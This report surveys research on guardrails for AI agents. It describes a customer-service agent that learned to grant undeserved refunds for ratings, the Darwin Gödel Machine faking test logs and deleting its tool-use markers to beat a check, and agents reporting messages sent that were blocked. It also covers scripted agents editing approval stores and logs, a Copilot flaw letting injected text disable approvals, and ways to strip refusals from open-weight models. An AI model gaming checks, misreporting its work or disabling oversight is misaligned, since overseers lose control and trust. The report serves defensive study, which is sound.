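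In one simulation, a customer-service agent much like the shop's dealt with customers for 100 rounds, remembering what it did and how they rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent earns high ratings in a way the business never intended.

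A shop could easily miss this problem, because customers who get refunds they don't deserve rarely complain. Nobody had attacked the agent, though a fraudster could deliberately teach it the same lesson by leaving a five-star rating. A cap in the payment service would limit the size of each bad refund but wouldn't stop the agent from giving $50 to everyone who writes in.

Seven leading models of 2025 also answered 40 test requests in sales, service, medicine and finance, with a set of past cases in memory for each request. More than 60% of the time, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business. In one test, an agent that had earned praise for reassuring patients told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Without the past cases, none of the models chose a harmful action. But the researchers wrote these cases by hand, so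 the experiment shows how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would accumulate it.

### How a better workflow can refuse less

The workflow experiment started with a single call to a model. An automatic search then ran for 20 rounds to find arrangements that scored better on programming exercises. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three solutions and a further step chose one. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to pick detailed answers, and the more detailed answer to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one.

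A rough calculation suggests this could explain roughly the whole drop. If each of the three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the choosing step picked a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests, which is close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Even so, a system can discard most of a model's refusals without changing how often the model itself refuses.

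Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage with short instructions. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the workflow's selection step.

| What changed | Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
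| Memory | Harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful result | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case. For one of the self-trained models, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Yong and Bach had much better results with 50 safety examples, perhaps because they mixed them into the training itself instead of adding them afterwards. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tests.

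The results for tools differ in having no "before" figure. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. For instance, a tool for unpacking archives might work well on trusted files but let a malicious archive overwrite a system file. Agents also rarely spotted malicious code hidden in outside software. Even the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of it, though a prompt to check for danger raised that to 69%. These flaws are serious, but they come from carelessness about security and don't show that a guardrail became weaker.

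### Later tests of agents that learn

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had updated themselves with agents that hadn't. The updated agents completed more tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7%) but also had more safety failures, with 1,105 in 3,435 attempts (32%). The other agents still had 833 (24%), about three-quarters as many. The researchers caution that the sequences of events they found may not represent everything the agents could do.

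An attacker can use the same learning process. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) gave agents some malicious tasks along with ordinary ones and let them save reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved at least some unsafe skills. In 19 combinations the agent later retrieved one, and in 15 this caused harm in a new session. A single successful task can produce a useful skill that contains an unsafe step, so deleting every suspect skill would also delete useful ones. Here a short attack had a lasting effect, but the agents were saving what had worked and still hadn't set out to weaken anything.

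For deployed agents that change themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change, a tested way to restore an earlier version, safety tests before an update goes live, and human review of any change to the agent's goals or safety limits. These measures would probably have caught the refund agent's new habit, as long as the agent couldn't edit the log or the tests.

### The agent that removed its own markers

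The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program, comes closer to deliberate removal of guardrails. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent.

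When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model underlying the agents, sometimes wrote a fake log showing that every test had passed, although it had run none. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, the log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent continued as if its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Whenever an agent used a tool, its program added markers to the record. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one. A hidden scoring function checked for such imitations and gave each agent a score of up to 2. The agents were instructed not to change the markers.

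Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, the second of which deleted the code that added the markers and recorded tool use in a different format. The scoring function then detected no imitated markers and reported success, although the agent could still invent results. The researchers noticed because they could read every change in the archive.

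Whether the check was in the agent's reach depends on which part of the check we mean:

| Within the agent's reach | Outside its reach |
|---|---|
| Its own Python code, including its prompts and tools | The weights of the underlying model |
| The code that added the markers | The function that looked for the markers and set the score |
| | The rules for keeping agents and choosing which to modify |
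| | The sandbox and its time limits |

The agent cheated without touching the scoring function, because the function relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. A shop would make the same mistake if it stored its refund limit safely in the payment service but let the agent report how much it had already refunded. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read the scoring function, so hiding it did help.

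This looks more like removing a guardrail than eroding one, because the edit broke an explicit instruction and the perfect score came from defeating the check. But the evidence is mixed on whether the edit was meant to defeat it. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which could be an honest attempt to tidy up or a cover for cheating. The system also keeps and builds on agents that score highly, so it can favour an agent that disables a check by accident as much as one that does so on purpose.

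The case supports only the narrower conclusion that, with no attacker involved, pressure to score well was enough to lead the agent to get past a soft guardrail, the instruction about the markers, and disable a check that depended on it. The paper gives no rate for this behaviour, and Sakana AI says only that it happened "in some cases". The markers were used to detect bad behaviour and didn't block any action, so removing them improved the agent's score but gave it no new powers.

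Zhang and colleagues suggest building a part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the system cannot modify. Later work has let agents modify more of the system. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both the code that does the tasks and the procedure that produces their modifications. The model's weights and the scoring stayed fixed. The rules for choosing which agents to modify also stayed fixed, except in some early experiments.

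### Open-weight models and the people who change them

In all the code experiments, the model could not change the weights that hold its trained refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the early findings. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless. Yang and colleagues removed safety behaviour with about 100 examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

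Researchers also found that some guardrails can be removed without further training. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction among a model's internal numbers largely controls whether it refuses. According to *INSEP* (2026), one calculated edit to the weights can now remove refusals permanently, and free software automates the work. In a New York Times article that The Star republished, the head of an AI security company said that this was very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone". His company sells protection against such risks, but the research also suggests that removing refusals has become easier.

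*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best recent comparison, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering, and tried 40 settings for each attack. It graded answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (specific, convincing help). For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while reducing the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. The limit on that reduction matters because a damaged model may agree to all requests but be unable to help with any of them.

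Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for honest work and unintentionally loses some of its refusals, from malicious tampering. A careful developer can retest the model after adapting it and repair what was lost, but this doesn't prevent malicious tampering, because someone who wants the refusals gone will skip the test.

Defences have mostly failed against determined attackers. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best result from independent testers at only several hundred. The tests of jailbreak defences showed the same gap between inventors' results and outsiders' results. External filters don't help either, since whoever runs the model can leave them out.

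Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that removing its refusals reveals little. This may help, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that researchers could, with little effort, give an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance by rearranging how its parameters represent the same behaviour. Filtering may therefore do little to stop tampering. A model that can search the web can also look up what it never learned, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem.

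The safest assumption about an open-weight model is that its refusals will be gone when someone tries to misuse it. OpenAI took this approach with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. That was some reassurance about gpt-oss, but each new open-weight model needs its own test.

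### What a system would need to remove its own refusals

In all of this work on open-weight models, people removed the guardrails. For a system to remove its own guardrails the same way, it would need write access to its weights. An agent that uses a commercial model normally doesn't have this access, because the weights are on the provider's servers and the agent only exchanges text with them. But if a company runs an open-weight model on the same machine as the agent's tools, the weights are an ordinary file that the agent can change if its permissions allow it.

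The altered weights would also have to be loaded. A running model usually keeps its weights in memory, so editing the file has no effect until the model restarts. An agent with access to other computers might avoid this problem by starting an altered copy and passing work to it. Altering a model takes less skill and money than it used to because free software automates most of the process, though a large model still needs expensive hardware.

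The system would also need a reason to remove its guardrails, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. A model whose refusals are intact may well refuse to remove them. If a jailbreak has fully unlocked the model, it already does what the attacker wants, so editing its weights would not help with the current task. The edit becomes useful if the breach is partial and some refusals still block the task, or if the goal extends to later sessions without the jailbreak.

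None of the experiments above met all these conditions. The self-trained models in Shao and colleagues' study changed their own weights, but through a training procedure that people had designed, and the loss of refusals was a side effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check, but its weights were frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe agents that could rewrite their own training programs, but left this for later because of the computing it would require.

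Such a system might lose its refusals without aiming to. If refusing a task lowers an agent's score, versions that refuse less will tend to score higher, and the search will build on them. Developers could lower the score for lost refusals, but the agent could then raise its score by interfering with that measurement, so they would also have to prevent it from changing the code that does the measuring.

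## Experiments comparing written rules with enforced ones

Writing a rule into a prompt takes seconds, while enforcing it in code takes a programmer's time, so a developer needs to know how much better enforcement would work. Several studies in 2026 gave agents the same or similar rules in both forms.

### The same rules in a prompt and in code

Hong and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agents with narrow jobs: an airline booking assistant, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for electronic medical records. The first two came with written rules, but the third had none about safety, so the researchers had language models generate some. The researchers then judged whether ordinary code could enforce each rule.

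Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. The share was highest for the car (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). The researchers considered six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Example for an airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Checking the details of a tool call | Refuse to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken |
| Restricting the form of the output | Reject anything that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
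| Enforcing an order of steps | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
| Controlling where information flows | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| Asking the user to confirm | Have the software, not the model, ask before each cancellation |
| Using a fixed reply | Show a standard summary after a cancellation instead of the model's own wording |

Most of the enforcement was simple. Checks on tool calls alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline rules, 65% of the car rules and 47% of the medical ones. Only five of the 93 rules, all of them medical, needed the more demanding mechanisms that enforce the order of steps or track information.

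In the experiment that followed, every agent had the full rules in its prompt. In one condition, code also rejected any tool call that broke an enforceable rule. In the other, the same code ran silently and only recorded violations.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
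| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations necessarily fell to zero with the code in place, because the same code both blocked and counted them. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. The agents completed more tasks with enforcement in every row, although developers often worry that guardrails get in an agent's way. The gains for the car and the medical records were too large to attribute to chance, but those for the airline could have been due to chance.

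Hong and colleagues suggest a reason, based on the run records. When code blocks an action, it returns an error that names the broken rule, and the agent can try a permitted alternative. Without the check, the forbidden action goes through and the agent finishes with the wrong result. At the shop, an agent that gets an error on a $400 refund can still pass the request to a manager, but one that has already paid can't take the money back.

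The prompt was least effective when a user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. In 50 extra medical tasks with a simulated user who did this, GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 62% of tasks. The figure rose to 78% when the agent had to write its own web requests instead of choosing from eight purpose-built tools. Narrow tools are a kind of enforcement, because an agent can't make a request that no tool offers.

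The best argument in the table for relying on better models is that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut airline violations from 52% to 20% without enforcement. The improvement may be a little smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. Both models are old, and current ones probably break fewer rules. But even at a 1% violation rate, a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month would have 100 violations. A one-line check would prevent violations of a refund limit, so it makes little sense to wait for a better model to follow that kind of rule.

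### A rules file for coding agents

Programmers often write their rules for coding agents in a file at the top of a project, which the agent's software loads into its input. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested such a file on current agents. The 278-word file included rules for handling money, passwords and user input. For comparison, some runs had no file and others had a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

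Three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) also faced four temptations. In one, a web service refused a request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In the others, the agent could use a destructive shortcut, follow an instruction planted in material it had to read, or install an unknown package that a project file recommended. The rules file had one added line about each temptation. The vendors' permission prompts were off throughout.

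The enforced version of the rules was a gate, a small program with no model in it that sat between the agent and the service. It blocked a fixed list of requests and logged each attempt. It covered every temptation except the package.

Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the gate, and in each case with and without the rules file. A mistake in the launch script applied the gate to every run, so the experiment can't show whether the file alone would have kept agents from breaking a rule that the gate enforced.

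With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked every forbidden request. All five runs involved OpenCode, which sent seven such requests in a row in one run. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in three of those. Each combination of file and temptation had only 15 runs, so the difference between three attempts without the rules file and two with it is not meaningful.

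A secondary result suggests that the file had some effect. OpenCode found a powerful access token in the project and used it on the service in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the file included a rule against using credentials the agent hadn't been given, no such token reached the service in any of the five runs. In one of them, though, the agent tried to use an administrator's token, and only the gate stopped it.

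The file also caused an unplanned problem. One line required agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and another required a unique key on any request that software might send twice, to prevent duplicate payments. Codex CLI applied the key rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete even though the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. The file changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points.

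Codex CLI's reading was defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. A programmer can make a mistake in a gate too, but the gate will block the same request from every agent, and its log will show the mistake. A badly worded sentence can go unnoticed until somebody switches models.

### Preventing an act or punishing it

Human societies try to make some crimes impossible, and they also punish offenders in the hope that fear of punishment will deter others. A threat of punishment is a soft guardrail because it works only if the agent is disposed to respond to it.

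Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared written rules with enforced ones by rebuilding Emergence World, a simulated town made by the company Emergence AI in which language models play the residents. In the original, a town of ten Grok agents turned violent, and all of them were dead within four days. The rebuilt town also had ten Grok agents. They could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate and steal from one another, and set fire to one another's belongings.

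Under prevention, software checked every action against a list and blocked the four crimes before they took effect. Under deterrence, the crime went ahead, a victim or witness could report it, and the software penalised the offender if the report was proven. One version of deterrence relied on witnesses, and reports succeeded about as often as real crime reports lead to legal action in New South Wales. The other used a signed record of every action, which could prove any true report.

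In five three-day runs of each condition, the town had 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 under deterrence with witnesses, and 260 under deterrence with a signed record. It had none under prevention, where the software blocked 37 attempts. The runs weren't a fair test of deterrence, because residents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did.

The researchers then let residents report from anywhere. About a third of crimes now led to a report, and the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Residents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it. Crimes by the nine residents who rarely offended fell proportionally more, from 28 to 11.

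Punishment had no visible effect on the main offender. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor had a written profile with an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also later attacked residents who had reported them.

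The penalties were also too small to outweigh the gains from crime. Intimidating somebody earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss would have been 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points, which is less than the gain. Witnesses proved about half of such reports, which cut the expected loss to 34. Even with perfect proof, residents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain. A bigger penalty might have deterred an agent that weighed gains against losses, but probably not one instructed to cause trouble, and a hijacked agent is in much the same position as Anchor.

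The result deserves some caution because all the agents used one Grok model, the crimes were moves in a game, and two of the researchers designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing. However, the researchers registered their plans in advance and published every run. Prevention also had a gap, because a list of forbidden acts has to include their substitutes. In one run of a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching.

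Prevention works only if whoever runs it is honest. In a final experiment, the residents belonged to three organisations, and the one that ran the checking software cheated. That organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against others. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations checked each action against their own copies of the record.

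### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A list of forbidden acts doesn't help much against prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants the agent to do something it is allowed to do, such as sending an email. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which instead controls what outside text can influence. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material.

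Suppose a manager at the shop asks an agent to read a customer's email and refund the order it mentions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. A planning model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the price, issue the refund.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model takes no further part in those steps.
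3. To extract the order number, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the call, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, the quarantined model may well be fooled. But the program has no step that sends the list, and the quarantined model can't add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only if the quarantined model has no control over which steps run.

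The email can still contain false data, such as somebody else's order number, and the program would then refund the wrong order without deviating from the plan. The tags and policies are meant to prevent this. For example, the shop's policy could block any refund whose order number came from an email unless the order belongs to the sender.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such tags and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system counts as trusted. Like the scheduling assistant's rule, this requirement is about differences between runs. Tagging enforces it by treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted, including much that is harmless.

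### What CaMeL stops and what it misses

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office-style tasks with attacks planted as instructions. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL's designers had reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% with no defence. The team behind the rerun adapted CaMeL's software to a different test set-up and had a competing system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks and let through four attacks. How much CaMeL reduces task completion probably depends a lot on the model, the settings and how well the tasks suit a plan fixed in advance.

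The guarantee also breaks when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator instructed both. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

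The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary containing that text into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request. Its planning model therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three copies of CaMeL had worked as designed.

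Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the linked version. The small gap between the last two figures is a reason to distrust averages, since the researchers had already built an attack that got through the separate copies. The linked version completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The researchers left the data policies off in these tests, so the figures measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

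CaMeL does much less to prevent unsafe behaviour that doesn't come from outside text. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tested three models for general unsafe behaviour with no attack present, and the average rate was 24.6% without CaMeL and 23.3% with it. This is expected from the design, because the interpreter carries out the planning model's plan even if the user's request is dangerous or the plan is careless.

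### The cost of blocking too much

A sandbox with no network connection prevents an agent from sending secrets to anyone, but also from sending a report to the person who asked for it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured both effects by giving a coding agent small tasks, some of which required it to upload a status report to an approved server. The agent also faced attacks meant to make it leak a secret, contact a forbidden server or change a protected file.

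The two controls tested were a guard and a sandbox. The guard checked each tool call before it ran, but looked only at where a request was going, not at what it contained. The sandbox cut off the network and made protected files read-only. The combined setup added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sent requests on the agent's behalf once the guard had approved them.

| Set-up | Harmful attack runs, small test | Ordinary tasks completed, small test | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Ordinary tasks completed, larger test |
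|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a check for copied secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but it also blocked every task that needed the network. Half of the ordinary tasks in the larger test needed it, so the 50% loss mostly reflects the choice of tasks. The mediator allowed uploads again, but it also let through some of the leaks because it would send anything to an approved address.

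The last row shows that checking message contents is hard. The added check refused any message containing a full line from the file of secrets. In the larger test, one attack got past the check in both of its runs by sending the secret without the label before it on the line.

Singh and Srinivasa then tried the opposite approach, listing the exact messages the agent could send. This blocked both runs of an attack, but it also blocked both legitimate messages, because the agent had written a line break in a different form from the one listed. When they changed the rule to accept either form, the legitimate messages went through and the attacks still failed. After each of the four refusals under the stricter rule, the agent reported that it had published the message. A shop that enforces its limits in code should therefore check the payment service's records rather than the agent's summary.

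These experiments were small, tested one model, and used attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. Even on these tasks, zero harmful runs in 36 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The experiments do show clearly that approving a destination is different from approving a message, and that a rule about one can leave the other unrestricted.

A monitor can recover some of the lost work by postponing its decision. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this from outside a coding agent's virtual machine. Suppose a setup guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever it saves a version of its code, which is both a common practice and a common attack. The monitor lets the agent continue on a private copy of the files. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks that request, and a language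 model reviews the evidence and discards the script.

On AgentDojo, a strict setting that refused everything that couldn't be approved under the written policy completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. A setting that postponed decisions completed 85.1%, about the same as with no defence (82.7%), and reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The tests detected no safety advantage for the strict setting.

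This arrangement combines both kinds of guardrail. The boundary around the virtual machine is hard, and nothing leaves without the monitor's permission. The decision about a doubtful action is soft, because an attacker might persuade the reviewing model, but that model rules only on cases the fixed policy leaves open. The monitor sometimes has to decide at once, such as when the agent needs a response to a web request before it can continue.

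### Starting from an agent that is already hijacked

Most of these tests measure how often an attack fools an agent and then causes harm. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker already controls the model and any code it writes. This case matters most for an agent that might remove its own limits, because the agent's restraint then offers no protection.

Commey observes that many real flaws in coding agents have the same form. The check works correctly, but it approves a name that a later step applies to something else. For example, a file called config.txt may be a link to the password file. Or a person may approve one set of changes, and the agent may add another before the approved action runs.

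His system, ZTAC, puts the agent in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or address a request would actually affect, applies the rules to that target, and confirms just before acting that nothing has changed. An approval covers one action on one object and expires after ten minutes. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox built from the same rules.

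Commey scripted 74 attacks, including reconstructions of ten publicly reported flaws, and checked whether each reached its goal.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Reported flaws that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 74 | 10 of 10 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 of 74 | 10 of 10 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox around commands | 56 of 74 | 6 of 10 |
| ZTAC | 2 of 74 | 0 of 10 |

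The middle rows resemble the protections on widely used coding agents, though Commey tested approximations rather than the products themselves. They are hard guardrails in that fixed code makes the decision, but they failed most of the time because too many routes bypassed them. Anderson's condition that a monitor must always be invoked explains most of the difference. In the third row, the sandbox covered the commands the agent ran but not the agent's own program.

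In one variation, Commey kept the broker but removed the sandbox around the agent. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker then succeeded. The agent's program edited the store of approvals to approve its own change, and it deleted entries from the log that would have recorded this. With the sandbox back in place, none of the ten worked. The attacks were scripts, so they show what a hijacked agent could do but not whether it would choose to do it. The results are still good evidence that premise 3 of the argument, the ability to act on the guardrail, can be made false in a working system.

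The two attacks that beat ZTAC disguised a secret and sent it to an approved address, the same weakness Singh and Srinivasa found. ZTAC held another 14 attacks for a person to review, and these are blocked only if the person refuses them. When Commey removed the approval step and let such requests through, 18 more attacks succeeded. In the test of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved everything, so nobody yet knows how well a tired programmer would review requests.

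With that reviewer readily granting approval, the agent completed 43 of 46 single operations and four of seven longer jobs. The single operations involved eight requests for approval. The other three longer jobs each failed for a different reason. ZTAC doesn't let programs start other programs, it protects the files that define a Python virtual environment (a project's private set of installed packages), and it doesn't support a shortcut for committing every edited file at once. ZTAC added about four thousandths of a second to a simple request.

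Commey also found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC while testing it, seven of them the kind of mismatch between name and object that it was designed to prevent. He wrote both the defence and the attacks, and he reports that adding attacks kept turning up new mismatches, so an outside team would probably find more. The trusted part of the system is about 3,200 lines of code, not counting the libraries it uses. That is small enough for people to inspect closely, but far larger than a check that compares a number with 50.

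### Rules that still need judgement

Code did best in these experiments when the rule was narrow and somebody could state it exactly. A check can compare a ticket's owner with the person asking, or block four named crimes. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that resist this treatment even in well-specified jobs:

- Rules about manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- Rules against making things up, such as giving customers only information that came from them or from the tools.
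- Rules about how to conduct a conversation, such as asking for a traveller's details before discussing the trip.
- Rules that depend on common sense, such as offering compensation only when a customer explicitly asks for it.

A learned classifier or a person has to judge rules that depend on facts no database records, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for something. The theorems on enforceable policies predict part of this.

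A designer can sometimes change a rule so that code can enforce it. The airline could split the booking agent in two, with one agent that collects personal details and another that starts only when the first has finished. That is stricter than the original rule and requires rebuilding the system. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that keeps the tool locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A fraudster can't persuade the agent to bypass that check, but a stranded passenger who writes "I'd like some money back for the hotel" gets nothing until someone tells them to reply with that exact word.

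Often nobody has written the rule down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify. In most, the agent was supposed to know what was unsafe without being told. Rules were clearest for agents with a single job, because a designer can list a booking agent's tools and the ways each could go wrong. Such a list would have no obvious end for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

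Writing the rule can also take knowledge that programmers don't have. In the experiment, ten medical rules that code could in principle enforce went unenforced because they required facts such as the right dosage units for particular drugs. A pharmacist could have supplied a table of units in an afternoon, and the check would have been a few lines of code.

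## Security reports of hijacked agents changing their own permissions

When Commey removed the sandbox from his test system, a scripted agent approved its own change by editing the store of approvals. Security researchers had already found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that many programmers use. In June 2025 Johann Rehberger, who tests AI systems for security flaws, told Microsoft that Copilot could turn off its own approval step, and that text planted by an attacker could make it do so.

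### The Copilot flaw

Copilot's agent mode can edit files and run commands inside a code editor. It normally asked the user's permission before running a command. But *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes how the agent could create and change files in the open project without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, and one setting turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of the editor included it.

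An attacker hid instructions somewhere Copilot would read them, such as a web page or a comment in a program. Copilot followed the instructions and changed the setting. The editor applied the change at once, and from then on Copilot could run commands without the user's approval. In Rehberger's demonstration, Copilot opened the calculator, which researchers use as harmless proof that they can run any program. He also showed a hijacked Copilot downloading malware and connecting the computer to a server that could control it remotely.

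A user watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop the attack. The editor showed each change with buttons to keep or undo it, but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot had already changed the file on disk by then. A GitHub researcher exploited the same gap between edit and review through a different setting, and the calculator opened before he could review the edit.

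Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reproduced it and later told him it was already tracking the problem. On August 12 the company released a fix and published the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft credited two other finders, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk. The official record lists a fix for Visual Studio 2022, although Rehberger had demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a different Microsoft editor.

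Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. An attack was simple and needed no account on the victim's computer, but the user had to do something to trigger it. The score reflects the ease of an attack and the damage it could do, not how often attacks happen. Microsoft knew of no real attacks and thought them unlikely. MITRE's catalogue entry of the same title (2025) includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the next day. That assessment also lists no exploitation, but it rates the technical impact as "total".

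### How closely it fits the argument

Copilot's approval step blocked the commands the attacker wanted to run, but Copilot could edit the file containing the setting that controlled this step. Only the model's disposition to stick to its user's request kept it from doing so, and the attacker's planted text overcame that disposition. The approval step ran on fixed code, but it was a soft guardrail because Copilot could turn it off.

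Li and colleagues showed that three coding agents could write to their own settings files, but did not show that the programs then adopted the new settings. In the Copilot case, the editor adopted them immediately.

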